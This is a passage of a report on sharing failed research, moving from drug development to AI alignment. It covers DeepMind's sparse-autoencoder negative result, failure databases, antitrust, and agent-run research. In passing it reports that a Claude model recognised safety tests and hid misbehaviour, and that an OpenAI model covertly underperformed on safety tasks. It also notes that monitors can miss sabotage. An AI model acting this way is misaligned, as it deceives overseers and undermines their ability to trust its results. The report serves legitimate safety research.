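To see what such a trial could save, suppose four companies would each spend $40 million to secretly test the same idea with different molecules. If the idea is right, each trial has about a 50% chance of success, as in the earlier example where some molecules are too poor to test the idea.

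| Plan | Total cost | Chance of at least one success if the idea is right |
|---|---|---|
| Four secret programs | $160 million | 94% |
| One open program | $40 million | 50% |
| Two open programs with different molecules | $80 million | 75% |

One open program would save $120 million but miss half of the good ideas. If every company trusted its result and stopped after a failure, patients could lose a drug that one of the four secret programs would have found. A second open program with a different molecule would reduce this risk, and the two together would still cost half as much as the secret trials. Companies could then review both sets of results before deciding whether a third attempt was worthwhile.

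The organizers expected to need roughly $200–250 million over five years. They hoped to work on about eight targets in each of two broad areas, centered on cancer and brain disorders. Most projects would have failed or still been in the laboratory after five years, so the money would have paid for only a few completed phase II trials.

Arch2POCM did not raise the money to run its trials as planned. One likely reason is that a company could read the results whether or not it had paid for them. If four companies split the cost of a $40 million program, each pays $10 million. A company that stays out while the others go ahead saves its share and still sees the results. Members would have helped choose which targets to test, but that gave a company little reason to join if it was happy with the others' choices.

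The lack of patents probably discouraged companies too, because data exclusivity for a new drug lasts about five years in the United States and ten in Europe, usually less than the time left on a good patent. A company already ahead on a target would also have been paying to help its rivals catch up, the same problem as in the model of two firms that hide their dead ends.

### The Structural Genomics Consortium

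The Structural Genomics Consortium has applied the same principle more successfully at an earlier and much cheaper stage. Since the early 2000s, charities, governments and drug companies have paid it to work out the structures of proteins that might matter in disease and to publish them without patents. It has released well over a thousand structures.

The consortium and its partners also make chemical probes, molecules that block a single protein well enough for scientists to see what that protein does. A probe doesn't have to be safe enough to be a drug, so it is a fairly cheap way to test an idea in cells and animals. Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, argues that such open work makes early drug research faster and less risky. Lee worked for the consortium, but its companies have kept paying for research that their competitors can use for free, which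 suggests they find it worthwhile.

The consortium also protects its members' plans. A company can nominate proteins for it to study, and the consortium keeps the nominations confidential, so rivals who see a published structure don't learn which company nominated the protein.

One of the best-known probes is JQ1, which blocks a family of proteins called BET. Scientists at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute developed it with members of the consortium, published it in 2010 and sent samples to laboratories around the world. Within a few years, several companies were testing their own BET inhibitors in cancer patients. The open probe helped them start sooner, but they ran their trials separately, so they could still repeat one another's failures. Arch2POCM was meant to prevent this repetition.

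The consortium now leads a project called Ligand-AI with Pfizer. To train AI models, companies, universities and hospitals are measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules, and they will publish the data. Since most molecules don't stick to most proteins, a complete record should consist largely of negative results. The companies can share these new failures without revealing what they tried in the past.

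Even so, Edwards, who runs the consortium, told Amsen that AI tools might shorten the first year of drug discovery to six months, in a process that takes 10 to 20 years.

### What a rival would find out

Suppose a company finds that its drug blocks the target enzyme well but damages rats' livers. A rival with a similar molecule could find this problem in eTOX if the company shared both the study and the structure. Arch2POCM would have made such a problem public if it arose in one of its own projects, along with any evidence from patients that blocking the enzyme doesn't help. With the other methods, the rival wouldn't see this particular failure, though they might help it avoid a similar one.

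| Method | What a rival can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| eTOX, study and structure shared | Which molecule harmed the animals, at what dose and in which organs | Often, why the company dropped it |
| eTRANSAFE, study partially shared | That some molecule caused this harm | The molecule, its target, the disease and the owner |
| MELLODDY | Slightly better predictions for the rival's own assays | Which molecules the others tested, and the results |
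| TuneLab | Predictions from models trained on Lilly's data | The molecules and results behind the predictions |
| Federated OpenFold3 | How a molecule is likely to fit a protein, if the rival is a member | The other members' structures, and molecules that did not bind |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Protein structures and probes that anyone can use | Which company asked for them, and what it does next |
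| Arch2POCM, as proposed | The molecule, its target and the trial results | Companies' separate work on the same target |

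## How alignment researchers share failures now

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. Nobody has to register an alignment experiment before it starts or report how it ended, so a failure becomes public only if the researchers, and usually their employer, choose to publish it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alignment teams that can study the companies' own unreleased models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute develop safety methods or test models. University groups mostly use smaller models that anyone can download. Researchers often move between these organizations or write papers together.

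A failed alignment project rarely ends as clearly as a failed drug trial. A team might build a tool to detect when a model is lying and find that it misses most lies. Or the tool might work, but no better than having a second model read the conversation, which is also a failure because that simpler method was already available.

### A test of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented recent case involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for making a language model's internal activity readable. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. People can't read these lists directly. An SAE is a separate network that turns a list x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z as well as it can:

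z = f(Ax + a)

rebuilt x = Bz + b

Training adjusts A, a, B and b to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of nonzero entries in z small. Researchers call each entry of z a latent and hope that it stands for a single concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check the latents against one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labeled examples.

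The team expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a probe that uses only a few SAE latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The test had four steps:

1. The researchers collected harmful and harmless requests and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model.
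2. They added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
3. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind.
4. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had never seen.

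The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fit those examples but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

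The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information that the probe needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to be responding to question marks. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The published gap between the two methods may therefore slightly understate how useful SAEs were.

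### What the test could show

When an alignment method fails, as when a drug fails, the fault could lie in the idea, in the version the team tested, or in the test itself. Other teams should respond differently in each case.

| Possible explanation | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| The model has no simple concept of harmful intent | Try SAEs on other tasks |
| Current SAEs miss or blur the relevant concepts | Build better SAEs |
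| The latents include accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones | Have people remove the accidental ones |
| Using fewer concepts does not help a probe with unfamiliar requests | Stop judging SAEs by this test |

Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. They also said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for the last explanation in the table. Even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into concepts people could understand, Marks wrote, probes built on a few of those concepts might not do much better on new examples. In that case the test is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. If a simple classifier does a job well enough, the job doesn't need interpretability. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones the probe could use.

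Another reader objected that the test began with a human definition of harm. An SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which would be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict when the model would refuse a request.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful requests matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if a linear probe can do it and SAEs can't. The researcher would have been happy if the SAEs had done only slightly worse than the probe, and took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

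Marks is probably right that the experiment doesn't show whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. But the result still matters to a team deciding where to spend its time, because a method that needs far fewer resources outperformed SAEs.

### The decision to do less

Smith and colleagues announced that they would make basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They planned to keep using SAEs as a tool and might return to the research if someone solved its main problems.

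They based this partly on their own test, which they called disheartening but insufficient by itself. They also relied on other researchers' findings that SAEs did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, at steering models' behavior, and in other uses of probes. Most successes came from rather artificial tasks.

A rough calculation shows how several weak results can justify such a decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that SAEs are a big advance. If they are, they should beat simpler methods on half of the tasks people try. If they aren't, they should do so on only a tenth. One failure lowers the chance that they are a big advance to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to about 9%. A team that knew only about its own failure could reasonably carry on, but it would probably stop if it knew about all four.

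### Waste or replication

The month before, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page. For each task, they picked whichever of several standard methods did best on a practice set and measured it on new data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results.

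With plenty of training data, the person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when there were few examples or when one answer was much more common than the other. When some training labels were wrong, they did no better than an ordinary linear probe. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse.

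SAE probes beat simpler methods on some tasks, so a team that had tried only those tasks could have published a success. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that some apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when they tested the simpler methods fairly. For example, an SAE helped them find mislabeled examples in a well-known data set, but they could also find them without one.

The DeepMind researchers knew about this study and went ahead with their own project anyway. The two projects ran in parallel, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team tested a safety task with jailbreaks, and used a chat model with SAEs it had adapted for conversation. The broader study could not show whether SAEs would do better in those conditions, so the DeepMind project was useful replication rather than duplicated failure.

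The overlap also makes the second result weaker evidence than a fully independent one would be. Both teams relied mainly on Gemma models and DeepMind's SAEs, so they could have missed the same things. If the two studies count as one defeat in the calculation above, the chance that SAEs are a big advance is about 15% instead of 9%. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, a safety organization, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

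More of the waste probably came earlier. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledged "significant tactical errors" in the team's year of work on SAEs. The team had concentrated on reconstructing activations more accurately with fewer latents, without knowing how much accuracy a useful SAE needed. The team thinks it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. Sharing failures could have helped only a little in 2024, because few people had run the tests that SAEs would fail.

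### What other teams did next

DeepMind's team described a broader change in its approach in the same December 2025 post. It no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer models, and now tries the simplest methods first on problems that matter for safety. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a data set for that purpose instead.

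One of its examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed never to misbehave in certain safety tests, but it had become good at recognizing that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this method.

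Anthropic continued to work on SAEs anyway. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool and presented a new variety. A month earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that replaces the latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

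Kantamneni, by then at Anthropic, was a lead author, and Marks was a co-author. Their team kept the idea of compressing activations into something readable but changed the form of the compression. A drug company does much the same when it keeps a biological target and designs a different molecule.

Others questioned whether anyone needs to translate activations this way. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence and could study most neurons directly. Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with a more detailed study of neurons in language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026).

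In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. It now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but also gives reasons that have little to do with SAEs. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigation now, and newer ones can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

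DeepMind's negative result may have contributed to Anthropic's decision 20 months later, but there isn't enough evidence to credit it with that decision. Anthropic kept improving SAEs in between, and the models changed a great deal. Krieger could compare thousands of drug projects with and without news of a rival's failure, but there are too few interpretability teams for a comparison like that.

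### Where researchers publish failures

Smith and colleagues published their results as informal notes on a forum because they did not think the material suited a paper. This format let them include half-finished experiments and explain how their priorities had changed, which a rival team would want to know. Marks and others could challenge them in the comments. The moderators of LessWrong, one of the forums that carried the post, promoted it partly because it reported negative results. Managers at drug companies usually get less credit for documenting a failure.

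Less prominent results can easily get lost. In the same discussion, another researcher reported finding in 2023 that linear probes were very good at classification but often relied on accidental patterns, and that they did not work for steering a model. The finding appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the researcher thought in hindsight that it should have been its own paper.

Company blogs are another outlet for small results, though companies don't have to post about projects that didn't work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explained in the October *Circuits Updates* that Anthropic's interpretability team uses these posts partly for minor findings it will probably never turn into papers, and that readers should treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Failed experiments would fit well there, but that month's only new post described an improved method. Anthropic's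 *Alignment Science Blog* also publishes shorter research reports, including new testing tools and a trial of whether its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company.

Machine learning researchers also have workshops for negative results. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* began at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, and a separate workshop on negative results in language research began the same year. An alignment researcher can submit to either, but both serve much larger fields and accept only work that someone has written up.

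Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a database where researchers would submit their plans before running experiments. A linked journal would promise to publish the results whatever they were. Others could then see what had already failed, and automated researchers might eventually search thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

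Scher concluded that a database of failed alignment research probably wasn't a good idea. A failure means little unless the researchers were competent, so someone would have to review each project, and the best reviewers have more valuable work to do. The database would lack private research, and some dangerous research should be kept out of it. It might also draw researchers toward the same few projects, as the prospect of learning from rivals seems to do in drug development, though it could stop them from all trying the same bad idea first.

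Whether sharing failures saves time overall could depend on how long they take to write up. Suppose a proper paper takes two weeks to write, and one in ten saves another team three months. Ten papers would then take 20 weeks and save about 13. If a rough note takes two days, ten notes would take four working weeks and could save the same 13, provided that readers trust them enough to act on them. This favors Scher's cheaper suggestions, which were small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

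Alignment research now has a dedicated journal, *The Alignment Journal*, though it does not specialize in failures. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on October 22 that it was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper.

Before the journal launched, a reader asked whether it would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results. One organizer thought this was probably a low priority, though the editorial board would decide. The organizer expected the journal's mostly theoretical papers to suffer less from publication bias than psychology does. The organizers also had no plans yet to support replications. These priorities are reasonable for a theory journal, but they offer little to a team with a failed experiment like DeepMind's.

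### What companies share with each other

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. All the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

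- Vulnerabilities: flaws that make a model less safe or secure, such as a jailbreak that works.
- Threats: attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might voluntarily tell a government about a new capability or early findings from its own attempts to break a model's safeguards.

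The list does not include failed research. A company could report a vulnerability if users got past its filter for harmful requests, but it would have none to report if it spent six months on a new kind of filter that turned out no better than a linear probe and was never used. Nothing the Forum has published suggests that members have to share methods they tried and abandoned, though they may discuss them informally, and outsiders know little about how the agreement works in practice.

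In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They looked for behavior such as flattering users or helping with misuse, and both published their findings that August. The tests gave each company an outside check on its finished models. A bad result could suggest that some part of the training had not worked, but it would not show which methods the developer had already tried and dropped.

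Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could ask members what hasn't worked, but companies can agree on standards without sharing their failed research.

### How much stays unpublished

Nobody appears to have measured how much failed alignment research stays unpublished. The evidence is mostly researchers' impressions, and much of it concerns safety research in general.

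*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research training program, collects several of these impressions. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it had published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and attempts to manipulate models. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

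The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months, and that former researchers said the company had grown wary of publishing anything that might help competitors or make its models look bad. Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that they were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Failures will often go unpublished for that reason, even if nobody wants to hide them. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution, and reports of failed safety methods often have no solution to offer.

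In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had failed to help with a practical task. The published record doesn't show whether other researchers had failed and not reported it, or whether hardly anyone had tried.

Researchers could count unpublished brain cancer trials because the US registry lists trials that have started. To do the same for alignment, someone would need a list of projects made before their results were known. Companies have such lists but keep them private. A training program like MATS could more easily follow up on its past projects. However, its participants are often new to the field, and their projects may fail for different reasons than a company's.

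## Could alignment organizations run an exchange of failures?

An alignment team that drops a method after six months of work is in much the same position as a drug company that drops a molecule. Each knows something that could save other teams time but has little reason to write it up. However, the two fields differ in ways that affect how willing organizations would be to share failures and how useful those failures would be.

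### Why sharing could be easier

A drug company that reveals a dead end helps a rival compete for the same patients. Most alignment methods, however, are not products. A tool for detecting when a model is lying, for example, brings in no revenue by itself. Much alignment research is therefore precompetitive, like the placebo data in the Alzheimer's database. One exception is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful, so a company could reasonably treat a failed attempt to improve it as commercial know-how.

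Alignment experiments are also easier to describe and check than drug trials. A rival can't rerun a phase II trial to check whether a company is lying about it. But many alignment experiments consist of code, data and a model that anyone can download, so another team can often repeat them within days. Akcigit and Liu's scheme for trading dead ends requires someone to verify each one. For alignment experiments, that would often take little effort, though it would still be hard if the experiment used a company's private model.

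AI companies also have more to gain from one another's safety. A drug company often benefits when a rival's drug fails, but an AI company could lose customers or face new restrictions after a serious accident with a competitor's model, and its own staff might be among the people harmed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that working together would give each company a stake in the others' commitment to safety. Felstead also considers exchanging alignment methods useful, partly because it avoids redundant work.

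Suppose that telling a rival about a failed safety method would cost a company 3, because the rival could spend the time it saves on a competing product. If the news makes a serious accident at the rival one percentage point less likely, and such an accident would cost the company 500, telling the rival saves the company 5 on average. The company should then share the failure even if it gets nothing in return. If an accident would cost it only 200, sharing would save it only 2, so it would keep quiet. Most single failures probably change the risk of an accident by much less than a percentage point. The motive to share is strongest when a rival might otherwise rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

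### Why a shared failure could be worth less

Drug companies published more of their failed trials once the US government required it, but no regulator requires anyone to report failed alignment research, so an exchange would rely on voluntary sharing. When drug companies shared data voluntarily, they mostly chose data that revealed little, such as placebo records or animal studies without the molecule's structure.

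Alignment researchers also have no agreed test for whether a method has failed. Drug developers name a trial's main outcome in advance, and they and regulators broadly agree on what makes a good trial. When Google DeepMind reported its poor results with sparse autoencoders, other researchers questioned whether the test was fair.

Few alignment results get an independent check either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low.

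Some null results in alignment look like successes. Navaie points out that alignment researchers often need to show what a system will not do. Suppose a team tests a model in 300 conversations and sees no deception. As a rough rule, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, so the model could still deceive users in about 1% of such conversations. The rate could be higher outside the test if the model recognized that it was being tested. An exchange should record the team's finding as a null result, with the number of conversations, not as proof that the model is honest.

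Finally, a failure may not carry over to the next model. Human biology hardly changes between one trial and the next, but AI companies release new models every few months. In the earlier example, one failed trial lowered the chance that an idea was right from 30% to about 8%, and a rival stopped because it needed at least 15%. Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that the old model's result also holds for the new one, and that otherwise the idea is as likely to work as before:

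P(works on the new model) = 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 30% ≈ 17%

The rival would rightly go ahead. A record of a failed alignment method therefore needs a date and the name of the model, and readers should trust it less as models change.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship program, found that methods for reducing misbehavior in small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers tested only successful methods on the larger models, so the result is little evidence of whether a method that fails on a small model would also fail on a large one.

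### Failures that are dangerous to publish

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A failed drug rarely creates one, but a failed safety method can.

| Failed project | What a detailed report could reveal |
|---|---|
| A filter for requests about biological weapons | How to get past the filter |
| An attempt to make a model forget how to write malware | That the model can still write it |
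| A monitor that missed sabotage by an unreleased model | That the model exists, what it can do and how to avoid the monitor |

The risk of publishing a failure depends largely on whether anyone uses the method. If a company tried a filter and never deployed it, a description of its flaws helps attackers very little. If the filter protects a public chatbot, attackers could exploit those flaws, so the company should fix them before publishing and warn other companies that use similar filters. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already share such warnings under their agreement. AI models also learn from public text, so a published account of what a monitor misses could end up in the training data of the models being monitored.

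Navaie proposes a four-level disclosure ladder and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. Such a procedure is needed because a company that decides alone what is too dangerous to share could also hide failures that are merely embarrassing. In Europe, drug companies must justify each deletion they want in the reports the regulator publishes. An alignment exchange could ask for the same, although companies would be unlikely to join if the exchange could publish over their objections.

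### What competition law allows

US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as price fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would normally apply this more lenient rule to an exchange of research results. The exchange could lower the cost of research and lead to better products sooner, both benefits that courts recognize. It could also harm competition, for example if members used it to learn each other's prices or launch dates.

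The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and later extended, gives joint research more protection. Its definition of a joint venture includes collecting, exchanging and analyzing research information. Courts must judge such a venture by the rule of reason. If its members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the activities they described can normally recover only actual damages, not triple. The government publishes the members' names and a general description of the venture's aims.

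The act does not protect sharing information about costs, sales or prices unless the research reasonably requires it. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and some that require members to share developments from outside the venture. An exchange would therefore need legal advice before requiring members to share their past failures. Making this voluntary would be safer.

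Companies used to have official guidance on such questions. The two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The withdrawal didn't change the law, but it left companies' lawyers with less to rely on, and the FTC's current chairman said it "left millions of businesses in the dark". DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the agencies began work on a replacement on February 23, 2026. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued new ones by early December.

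### Sharing results and agreeing on pace

The legal dispute over AI safety in 2026 has mainly concerned a different kind of cooperation. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, the plaintiffs' best argument is that limiting technical progress is like limiting output, but they will have more trouble showing that such a recent agreement has already harmed consumers.

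AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that regulators and courts may not be allowed to excuse an agreement that reduces competition because it improves safety. The expert cited a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive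 bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

The panel did not consider the sharing of research results, but the engineers' case shows why it matters that sharing results differs from agreeing to a slowdown. A slowdown limits competition, and its main defense is safety. An exchange of failures can be defended on ordinary economic grounds, because members waste less and each still decides what to build and when to release it. One company may tell another that a new filter performed no better than a linear probe, but the two should not agree to withhold models until someone finds a better filter, or even to abandon this kind of filter.

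An exchange would have to keep some details, such as launch dates, out of its records. An organization could write "we stopped because the team had other priorities," but "we stopped because the model ships in March" would reveal too much. Open membership would also help, since an exchange limited to the largest companies could put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. The organizers of an exchange could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this for safety cooperation. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about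 possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An exchange of failures would be a fairly easy case to start with.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which makes failures both more numerous and cheaper to record. The study by Chen and colleagues included a small exchange of results among agents. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, in small public models. For each problem:

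1. Four agents running on a smaller model surveyed earlier research.
2. Five research agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored it on several safety tests and checked that its general abilities had not dropped too far.
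5. The result went to a shared forum, which the agents could read before their next attempt.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each problem closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the gap to a perfect score. On all seven problems where experienced researchers also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

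How many of the other methods failed depends on the standard. Hardly any were the best for their problem. In two longer runs on larger models, the agents made 41 and 112 more submissions after finding the eventual winner, and none beat it. But many methods worked to some extent. In a more realistic test of deception, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4. A method near the bottom made the model worse, with a score of 8.1. An exchange would lose much of this information if it labeled every method except the winner a failure.

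Chen and colleagues also tested the agents without the forum. On the flattery problem, agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could see one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. This is only weak evidence for sharing, because each version was run once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than 6.2 percentage points. The forum also contained successes, so the comparison can't show how much the failures helped.

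An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of 160 methods, plus half an hour of computing per method. At that price, a duplicated failure hardly matters. Ten minutes of a person's time to read about one would cost $25, more than running the experiment again, so records of such small experiments are worth keeping only if other agents read them.

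Records of large experiments are more valuable to share. The two longer runs each used 96 processors for a week. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't repeat such an experiment because they don't have the model. Companies also have the most reason to keep failures like these secret.

Automation could also fill an exchange with false failures. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. A null result from an agent may therefore mean the agent didn't really try, so a record should name the model that did the work.

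### Shared memories of failed experiments

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Hanchun Wang, 2026) describes a way for agents to learn from one another's failures. After a failed attempt, a separate agent writes a short record of what went wrong, how broadly the conclusion applies and what to try instead. Before its next experiment, a research agent must accept or reject each record and explain why.

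In one task, three attempts to train a neural network on brain-wave data ran out of time. The record included the common problem, that such networks were too slow on the available computer, and a suggestion to use a simple regression instead. A new agent followed the suggestion and passed.

Agents passed 31.6% of 38 scientific coding tasks at the first attempt and the same share when they simply tried again. With a record of one failure, they passed 36.8%, a gain of two tasks. With a record that summarized three failures, they passed 47.4%, one task more than the 44.7% passed by agents that saw the full output of their earlier attempts. The summaries were shorter than the full output, but the whole process took almost twice as much computing because of the extra attempt and the writing of the summary. The extra computing would be worthwhile only if several agents used the same record.

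Wang also tested agents on three new problems in mathematical physics. They solved none without records, one with records of earlier successes, and all three with records of earlier failures. Three problems are too few to prove much, but the records of failures plausibly helped because a method that worked on one set of equations often broke down on another, and the records described where that happened.

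*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) goes further and proposes markets for failed results. It argues that sharing failures may become more important as AI does more research, because agents built on similar models will tend to have similar ideas and may all pursue the same dead ends.

In one version of the market, subscribers would see summaries and pay extra for the details. In another, each laboratory would publish a hash of every experiment's settings. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can recover the text from the code. An agent planning an experiment would hash its own settings and look for a match. If it found one, it could pay to see the result.

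Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that Arrow's information paradox remains a problem. A match would reveal much of the result for free, since a company that had succeeded would probably have announced it. A rival that suspected a company of trying one of a thousand settings could also compute all thousand codes and look for matches. Companies could miss useful matches too, because two nearly identical experiments would have completely different codes unless everyone described them in the same standard terms.

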